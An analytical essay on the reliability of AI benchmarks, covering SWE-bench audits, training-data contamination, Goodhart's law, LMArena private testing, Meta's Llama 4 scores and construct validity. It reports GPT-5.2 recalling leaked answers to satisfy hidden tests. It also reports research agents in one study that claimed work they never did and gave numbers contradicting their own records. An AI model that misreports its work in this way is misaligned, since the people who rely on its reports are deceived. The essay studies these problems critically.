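OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company tried to correct this because it used the benchmark to track how well its models could act on their own, as part of its framework for judging dangerous abilities. It hired software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three independently reviewing each one. The 500 tasks kept after review became SWE-bench Verified.

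Scores on the cleaned set became a standard part of new model announcements, so many laboratories working on coding aimed to raise them. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The score alone could not show whether the remaining tasks were very hard or flawed.

### The audit

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported the results of a new audit. OpenAI had run its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

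| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails, because the tests can't start. Another task comes from a fix for three separate issues in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

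The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, though some press reports applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks would score 83.6%. On this calculation, a model at 80.9% has solved about 97% of the sound tasks and can gain only 2.7 more points.

The calculation assumes that models always fail the faulty tasks, but they sometimes solve them. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, and a model with a score of 80.9% solved them too, that model would have solved only about 89% of the sound tasks and failed about 44. The same score could therefore come from a model that has solved nearly all the sound tasks or from one with much more room to improve.

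The audit also provides little evidence about the other 362 tasks, which o3 could solve reliably. Probably few of these reject correct answers, but some may accept wrong ones. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of such projects reviewed code that had passed the tests and would have turned much of it down. METR's main analysis assumed that the benchmark never rejects code a maintainer would accept, but OpenAI's audit suggests that it sometimes does.

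Estimates of the number of faulty tasks differ. *State of Benchmarks* cites Epoch AI's figure of 5–10%. It also discusses a task whose description mentioned one issue, but whose official fix dealt with five and ran to more than 150 lines. It found no submission, out of more than 100 published, that had solved this task. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Even the low estimate is a problem once models score around 80%. If 5% of tasks reject every correct answer, those tasks account for a quarter of the failures of a model that scores 80%, and half the failures of a model that scores 90%. These faults can decide how the top models rank, though they hardly mattered when models scored 30%.

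### Finding leaked answers

GPT-5.2's success on the 31 tasks was also OpenAI's first sign of contamination. One task concerns Django, a popular system for building websites. The task's tests require a setting called "edit_only" that its description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1, and it included the setting because the hidden tests might check for it. Its training data had included information about the finished software, although the task was supposed to start from the code before the change.

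OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. For every task in the benchmark, it had GPT-5 question three other models: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the task's description, official fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to repeat them, changing its approach as it went. Another model judged how much of the answer the questioned model had revealed. If it had revealed a lot, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions.

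All three models could reproduce details of at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for one task after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the corrected line of code.

These examples make it nearly certain that the models had seen the material in training, because nobody could guess a stranger's comment word for word. But they don't show how many points the models gained from it. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, and a model may recognise a solution and still have to work out how to apply it. Failing to extract an answer from a model also doesn't show that the answer was absent from its training data, since a different prompt might have worked.

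We can estimate the effect on a score under assumptions. If a model has seen the answers to a share c of the tasks, solves a share q of those, and solves a share p of the rest, its score is

(1 − c)·p + c·q.

Suppose a model can solve 70% of programming tasks it has never seen. If it has seen the answers to a fifth of a benchmark's tasks and solves 95% of those, it scores 75%. A rival that has seen no answers and solves 73% of the tasks ranks below the first model, although the rival is better at programming.

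Leaked answers help most on faulty tasks, where a model cannot deduce the function name that a hidden test requires. Close to the ceiling, a model may therefore gain a few points only because it has memorised more answers. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

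According to METR, Anthropic's models held the top score for most of the benchmark's history, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to withdraw it. But OpenAI's evidence covers its own model too, and anyone can look up the tasks it describes and check whether their tests are unfair.

A small leak can raise a benchmark score as much as a real improvement. On a test of 500 tasks, 20 leaked fixes could produce Team A's four-point gain in the invented laboratory, and newly collected code could easily contain them. The equal-practice check would not reveal the leak, because the exercises don't give the older model the 20 answers. To detect it, the laboratory would need tasks whose solutions did not exist when it collected the data.

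### The recommended successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and come from a wider range of projects, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix in OpenAI's contamination checks. But SWE-bench Pro also relied on tests written for other purposes.

A day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The audit was done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the original programmers had made "is not one of" work exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark kept their mistaken tests, so a correct solution fails.

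In May 2026 Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured how often automatic grading went wrong on SWE-bench Pro and on its own benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked a language model to judge whether the code solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE.

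If those rates held for every model, one that truly solved a share p of tasks would score

0.76·p + 0.085·(1 − p) = 0.085 + 0.675·p.

A model that solved 60% would score 49%, and one that solved 70% would score about 56%. The models would still be in the right order, but a real lead of ten points would shrink to less than seven, so a laboratory would need about twice as many tasks to detect it with the same confidence. Datacurve has an interest in these results, and the language model it uses as a judge can also make mistakes.

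OpenAI's own audit, published later in 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, supports the main finding. It covered the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

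The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Not all of these faults lower a model's score. According to the engineers, the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that check too little and so let bad code through. That leaves about 25% of tasks where the main problem was an unfair test or a poor description. If models always failed these, none could score above about 75%, but the best model reached 80.3%. Some models must have passed tasks that the reviewers thought unfair, either by guessing or remembering what the tests required, or because the reviewers were too strict. As with SWE-bench Verified, we can't judge a model's skill by how far its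 score is from a supposed ceiling.

The speed of the audits is more encouraging. OpenAI says that models can now inspect tasks and tests at a depth that was too expensive until recently, and the LessWrong author checked 100 tasks within a day of the recommendation. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI had started an initiative to audit benchmarks. A laboratory can now reasonably audit a benchmark before adopting it as a target, whereas OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro only after recommending it.

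### The next coding tests

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid these faults, with tasks and grading rules written by paid contributors. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 original tasks across 91 projects in five programming languages. The task writers never add the solutions to the public projects, which makes leaks less likely. They also write each grading program by hand to check what the finished software does, rather than how it was built.

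FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, has the maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria for each task. Some are essential, and a solution that fails one of those gets no points. In October 2026 Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version, in which the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. These are the scores of six models on both versions:

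| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Scores on the older version were far below the maximum, but the six models were within eight points of each other. On the new version their scores span almost 22 points, and SWE-2 has dropped from third place to last. The top two models kept their places and now have a clear lead over the rest.

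### Whether replacement can keep pace

These tests took a lot of expert work to build, and they may not last long. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a personal post by a researcher at METR, is pessimistic about using benchmarks to set upper bounds, which are limits on what a model can do. Showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires tasks that it fails, and the post argues that these were already hard to find in fixed benchmarks in early 2025.

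In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host suggests to two colleagues that a good benchmark can now cost millions of dollars and may be saturated within a year or two. The host adds that if a benchmark takes six months to build, models may have mastered it by the time it is ready.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds its tests, accept that benchmarks are getting more expensive. Adamczewski argues that their benefits are growing too, because knowing what a model can do matters more when the model is powerful. He says that if every other benchmark were saturated, the team with the only unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests comparing the cost of benchmarks with AI companies' revenue, which has also grown enormously. A few million dollars is small by comparison.

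The argument about value is convincing for the large laboratories, which would waste far more than that on a training run guided by a useless score. It is weaker for universities and non-profit groups, which have produced many of the widely used benchmarks but don't earn more when a test becomes more valuable to OpenAI.

More money can pay for more engineers to write tasks at the same time, but somebody still has to design the test and check that it works, so some delays remain. When pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that AI doubles the speed of his own work on benchmarks, but added that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham thinks AI helps less with finding open mathematics problems for a test, because the hard part is having the idea.

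If a test takes six months to build and stays useful for eight, one team can always have a working test by starting the next one within two months of finishing the last. If the useful life falls to three months, two teams have to work in parallel. If AI then halves the building time, one team is enough again. New tests can therefore keep replacing old ones in time as long as AI shortens building time about as much as it shortens useful life.

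But this assumes that builders know how hard to make the test. They have to guess how capable models will be when it is finished, and they are often wrong. Adamczewski meant MirrorCode, his own benchmark of large programming tasks, to be very hard, but models had mastered many of its early tasks before its release. Burnham suggests publishing a few sample tasks first and dropping the project if models solve them. He also sees value in a test that is saturated on its first day, since it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. That number is useful to a public that wants to follow AI, but not to a laboratory choosing between two changes.

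### Harder tests and their costs

Classic reasoning tests used only text, had answers that were easy to grade, took experts no more than a few hours, and were still too hard for models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that a new test has to give up at least one of these features. For instance, it can use pictures. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part, the best models got about 40% right.

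Test makers can also set problems that no human has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 open problems from a list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. No complete solution was known when the test began, so none could have leaked.

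GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other models solved none. This leaves plenty of room for progress, but for now the test can't rank those four models any better than a saturated one could. A test this hard is useful mainly for noticing when models reach a new level. Jeff Dean's preferred starting range of 10% to 30% avoids the ranking problem.

Mathematicians can instead keep writing new problems of moderate difficulty. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, does this in batches of ten. For the third batch, in October 2026, thirty experts met for two days to grade the solutions of five systems. The best system, a harness built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and Astra on its own solved seven. Together the systems solved all ten, so the next batch, due in January 2027, will need harder problems to distinguish the best systems.

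Ten problems are also too few to rank close competitors, since a lead of two problems could easily be luck. Each extra problem means more work for the experts who grade the solutions.

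## What happens when the score becomes the goal

Ceilings, faulty tasks and leaked answers can ruin a benchmark even if everyone involved only wants a better model. When a laboratory rewards people for a score, it also gives them a reason to raise the score in ways that don't improve the model. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who observed in his work on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. A high benchmark score becomes weaker evidence of a good model once developers have an easier way to raise the score than improving the model.

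### Measured and unmeasured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this incentive problem in a 1991 paper. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bigger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results, which might lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can work better than a reward for the tasks that are easy to measure.

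Suppose an AI team has 10 units of effort. It spends m units on something an eval measures, such as solving coding tasks, and u units on something the eval doesn't measure, such as admitting uncertainty. The score is √m and the model's true value is √m + √u. Because of the square roots, the first unit of effort on either kind of work helps more than the tenth.

| Measured work | Unmeasured work | Score | Value |
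|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

A manager who looks only at the score sees it rise 41% from the first row to the last and misses the 29% fall in the model's value. Most of that loss comes at the end. Moving the first two units raises the score by 18% and lowers the value by only 2%, but moving the last one raises the score by 0.16 and lowers the value by 0.84. Moderate pressure to raise a score may therefore do little harm, as long as some effort still goes into everything else.

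The problem is also mild when the two kinds of work improve together. Suppose each unit of measured work helps the unmeasured side as much as half a unit of direct effort would, a spillover of 50%. Putting all 10 units into measured work then gives a value of √10 + √5, or 5.40, compared with 4.97 for an even split. A team that cares only about its score would therefore do what the laboratory wants. In this example, that holds as long as the spillover is at least about 38%. If it is only 10%, chasing the score gives a value of 4.16, compared with about 4.60 for the best split.

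How much spillover a real laboratory gets probably depends on how it raises the score. More computing power or better pretraining tends to improve many abilities at once. Extra training on one kind of question may improve little else. In the invented laboratory described earlier, Team B's mathematics training made the model worse at following instructions.

### Practising on near-copies

In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, Mark Chen described a way to inflate a benchmark score that OpenAI's staff call "benchmaxing" among themselves. A developer finds tasks that closely resemble the benchmark and overtrains the model on them. The model gets better at that narrow kind of task, but its score no longer reflects how well it does on others.

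A developer can train a model towards a benchmark without using the test questions, as with training on the test task, described earlier. SWE-bench, for instance, uses faults from 12 Python projects. A developer could leave out every fault in the test and still train on thousands of others from the same projects. The model would learn how those programmers name and organise things, which is of limited use to a customer with different software.

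A company that wants a good coding model has to train it on coding tasks, and some of those tasks will resemble the test, so no sharp line separates benchmaxing from ordinary training.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A company can also inflate a score without any extra training by submitting many variants of a model and publishing only the highest result. Suppose it submits 27 equally good variants, and each measured score is the true score plus some luck. If the luck follows a bell curve, each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high. The chance that all 27 stay below that level is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, so the best one will exceed it nearly half the time. On average, the best of 27 scores about 2.0 standard deviations above its true quality. The average is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

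The first few extra attempts therefore add the most. If the variants differ in quality, the highest scorer is likely to be one of the better ones. Its published score is still too high on average, but part of its lead over the other variants is real.

### How LMArena turns votes into a rating

The best-documented case of this kind concerns LMArena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site's ranking became one of the most closely watched in AI, partly because visitors can ask anything they like.

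A simple percentage of wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for rating players from the results of their matches. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%. If A is 100 points ahead of B, and B is 100 ahead of C, the method predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

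This works only if the votes are a fair sample and each model's rating comes from similar kinds of prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the April 2025 study of private testing, argues that LMArena's practices broke these conditions. It used data on about 2 million votes and 243 models. The study acknowledges that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

### Private tests and unequal data

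The researchers collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and found many models under code names. They asked these models who had made them. By this count, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Models can be wrong about who made them, so the counts are approximate. The NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it only to "one provider".

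To see how much a second attempt could help, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two variants of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The study also estimates that Google received 19.2% of all LMArena data and OpenAI 20.4%. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt that LMArena's users send to it, while the maker of a model hosted elsewhere could ask for only 20% of the data involving its models. LMArena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

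This data helps because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, the researchers fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the same amount of training but different shares of LMArena data. They scored the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using another language model to judge whether each answer was better than one from Llama 3.1 8B:

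| Share of LMArena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on academic questions fell slightly. This fits the multitask model with little spillover, since shifting a fixed training budget towards one test brought a large gain on that test and none on the other. But MMLU is only one comparison, and the model might have improved in kinds of conversation that neither test covers.

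The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its rating from older prompts while users' prompts change, for example with more written in languages other than English. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a shift changed the order of all four.

### LMArena's reply

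LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. In March 2024 the site published rules for testing unreleased models, and it says any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena says it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

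But LMArena also promises in its reply that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules were unclear on this. A developer that didn't know to ask would have been at a disadvantage, even if LMArena would have said yes.

LMArena correctly says that the 17-point gap between the two identical models was within the expected margin of error. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of several results is exploiting that error.

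The main disagreement is about how much private testing raises scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replies that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores differ. It calculates that luck adds only about 11 points when a company tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

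A rough check supports LMArena on this point. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should come out about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 should come out about 22 points too high. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how well the variants please voters. Companies that can test many variants would still have an advantage, but most of the gain would not be an error in the rating.

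The part of a score that is due to luck also shrinks as new votes arrive after release. If a model's score is 22 points too high after its first 1,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will cut the error to about 5 points, but only after the launch-day headlines have appeared.

The Decoder reports that LMArena's founders also argued more broadly that it is a good thing if private tests help companies build models that millions of people prefer. In terms of the multitask model, they are claiming that the rating measures most of what matters. That claim is reasonable for tone and clarity but much weaker for accuracy, since visitors often don't know the answers to their own questions and may vote for a confident mistake.

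LMArena has since changed some of its rules. It first promised that if a company tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. The later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* applies a similar mark to any model that users tested anonymously before its release. Arena now also shows the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, given the uncertainty in the ratings.

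The study's two main recommendations were a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. The policy adopts neither, so companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating has settled.

### Llama 4

The dispute drew on a scandal from earlier the same month. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick. It advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417 for Maverick, which put it in second place, and stated that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version".

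Users soon noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved differently from the experimental version on LMArena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. It dropped to fifth under LMArena's style control setting, which adjusts the ratings for length and formatting. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

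LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But Meta did not tell readers that the rating was little guide to the performance of the model they could download. Lambert called this "sneaky" in Interconnects' *Llama 4* and criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main marketing claim.

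LMArena has since tightened this rule too. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a place on the leaderboard shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can retest it.

In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different versions of the model for different tests to raise its scores.

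Meta's announcement and LMArena's later ranking show that the company advertised a score from a model it had customised for voters and did not release, and that the released model ranked far lower. LeCun's remark suggests that Meta did something similar on other benchmarks, but this rests on his word. He was leaving to start his own company and, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* shows, was openly critical of Meta's AI work.

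A more serious accusation, that Meta had trained the models on test questions, remains unproven. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI at Meta, said the company "would never do that" and attributed the uneven quality users saw to services that had not yet set up the models properly. LeCun's remark doesn't support the accusation, because a company can choose a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions.

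The released Maverick was a respectable model, but the LMArena rating had made it look like one of the best in the world. Artificial Analysis first scored it at 49 on its index of standard tests, close to GPT-4o at 50. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Llama 4 also shows how a company can mislead readers through its choice of tests. Meta advertised that Scout could handle inputs of up to 10 million tokens. Its evidence included a test of whether the model could find a fact hidden in a long text, a kind of test Jeff Dean considered too easy to guide further work. The website Fiction.live tested whether models could follow a complicated story. With 120,000 tokens of text, the Llama 4 models Scout and Maverick got 15.6% and 28.1% right, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. Meta's results may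 well have been accurate, but readers could learn little from them about how the models would do on a harder task with long texts.

Choosing which benchmark results to publish can make a model appear to lead an equally good rival. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 benchmarks. By luck, each will come out ahead on about ten. If one company publishes only the ten that its model won, the scores in its table will all be correct, and its model will lead on every benchmark shown.

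*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studied which scores companies choose to show. It covered the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 in a single release. Only about 17 were mentioned by six or more developers. Even the most popular, the 2025 edition of the mathematics test AIME, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

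A reader who wants to compare two new models will therefore often find few scores in common. The labels that announcements give to benchmarks don't help much either. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. Several of the most popular tests are said to measure general knowledge or reasoning, so a rising score makes a model seem closer to replacing skilled workers. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models. None of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements dealt with safety or bias, which companies usually cover in separate technical documents.

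The study shows that the selection is inconsistent, but not how much of this is deliberate. Baack and colleagues had only the scores companies published, and proving cherry-picking would require the ones they held back. Companies also have innocent reasons to change benchmarks. Old ones become saturated, a coding model needs different tests from an image model, and some tests were new in 2025. The study left out technical reports, which may contain more scores in common.

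The announcements are also a poor guide to the scores a company uses to direct its research, since its internal evals may be quite different. A laboratory could advertise flattering benchmarks and still make its decisions with sound ones. The danger is that managers start to ask for better scores on the advertised benchmarks because customers and journalists will see them.

### Whether inflated scores are found out

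One counterargument is that cheating doesn't help a company for long. Competitors have a reason to check each other's claims, users notice when a model disappoints them, and new tests appear that nobody has had time to prepare for. If everyone expects inflated scores to be exposed, a company gains little from one and risks its reputation.

Llama 4 is good evidence for this view. Outsiders exposed the problem within days, and the downloadable model had its own rating a week after the announcement. The consequences inside Meta were also severe. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". In other cases, competitors helped expose problems. Researchers at Cohere helped reveal private testing on LMArena, and OpenAI published the faults of a coding benchmark on which Anthropic had usually led.

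But Llama 4 was unusually easy to catch, because the gap between second and 32nd place was enormous and anyone could download the released model and compare it. A smaller exaggeration is much harder to notice. A model rated 20 points too high would be expected to win about 53% of votes against an equally good opponent with an accurate rating, but will actually win 50%. No individual user could notice that difference, although 20 points may be enough to move a model up several places.

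Outside tests can also be wrong at first. Artificial Analysis gave Scout a score of 36, then raised the score to 43 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Anyone who had compared Meta's claims with the first score would have thought Meta had exaggerated more than it had.

Companies don't always stop citing a benchmark after its flaws are made public. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark in company announcements came after this report. Companies may have found it awkward to drop a test that their rivals still advertised.

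The reply therefore holds fairly well for large exaggerations about public models, once people have had time to test the models. It is much weaker inside a laboratory, where the score influences decisions months before any user or competitor sees the model. A team that tries 27 data mixes and reports only the best result can mislead its colleagues, who may then build the next model on a gain that came from luck.

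## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure

Even when a laboratory runs a sound test honestly, with no leaked answers and no picking of the best result, people can draw the wrong conclusion from the score. This is the problem of construct validity. For example, people often describe GPQA as a test of "PhD-level science". When a model scores 90%, they may conclude that it can answer such questions, then that it reasons well about science, and finally that it could do a scientist's work. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the last.

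### From a GPQA score to a scientist's work

GPQA took a lot of effort to make. On Epoch AI's podcast about whether benchmarks are doomed, Greg Burnham says many experts reviewed each question and tried questions from other fields, so the makers knew the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists. A web search isn't enough to find the answers. Companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

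Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like a psychological test. In their account, a score supports a conclusion only together with certain assumptions, and bolder conclusions need more of them. Applied to GPQA, their scheme looks like this:

| Conclusion | Kind of inference | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| It would get about 90% on new questions of this kind | Generalisation | The model has not seen the test, the questions are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them |
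| It does as well on other science tests | Extrapolation | Its performance holds up with different questions and scoring rules |
| It reasons well about science | Conceptualisation | The test's task matches what we mean by scientific reasoning, the questions cover it, and the score reflects doing it well |
| A laboratory should give it a scientist's work | Decision | Acting on the score is useful, treats people fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

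The generalisation is the easiest to check. With 198 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the true rate is probably between 86% and 94%. A similar score on new questions written in the same way would be good evidence that the model had not memorised the old ones.

It is hard to show that a model reasons about science, because it may know the answer to a question without working it out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends testing separately whether the model knows the facts a question requires. If it knows them all and still gets the question wrong, it has probably failed to combine them. The model should also do well when it has to write its own answer, since practice with multiple-choice questions can raise its score without adding knowledge.

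A benchmark's scoring rule can also fail to match the ability it is meant to measure. ImageNet's competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a program could get full marks for labelling a photograph of a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", while a program that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get none, even if the dog was sitting in a street.

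A scientist also has to choose a question, design experiments, notice when a method isn't working and report the results honestly. GPQA tests none of this, so testing it requires giving models the work itself. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) did this with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Meeting every condition is a strict standard, and an agent that fell just short could still be useful. The integrity failures are more serious, because a scientist would have to check everything in such a paper.

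Even a model that can do the work may be a bad choice in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In 2017, 160 teams built models to predict life outcomes for 15-year-olds, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that this only shows that life outcomes are unpredictable if the models were varied enough, the dataset was large enough and the survey asked about the things that matter. Likewise, a low score on an AI benchmark only shows that a model lacks an ability if the tester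 has ruled out other causes, such as a poor harness or a small budget.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues studied how well benchmark makers deal with these questions. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including what it was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from and how its makers scored them.

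Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere. These were the main ones:

- **Definitions.** 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested. "Harmlessness" is an example.
- **Tasks.** Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- **Choice of items.** 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.
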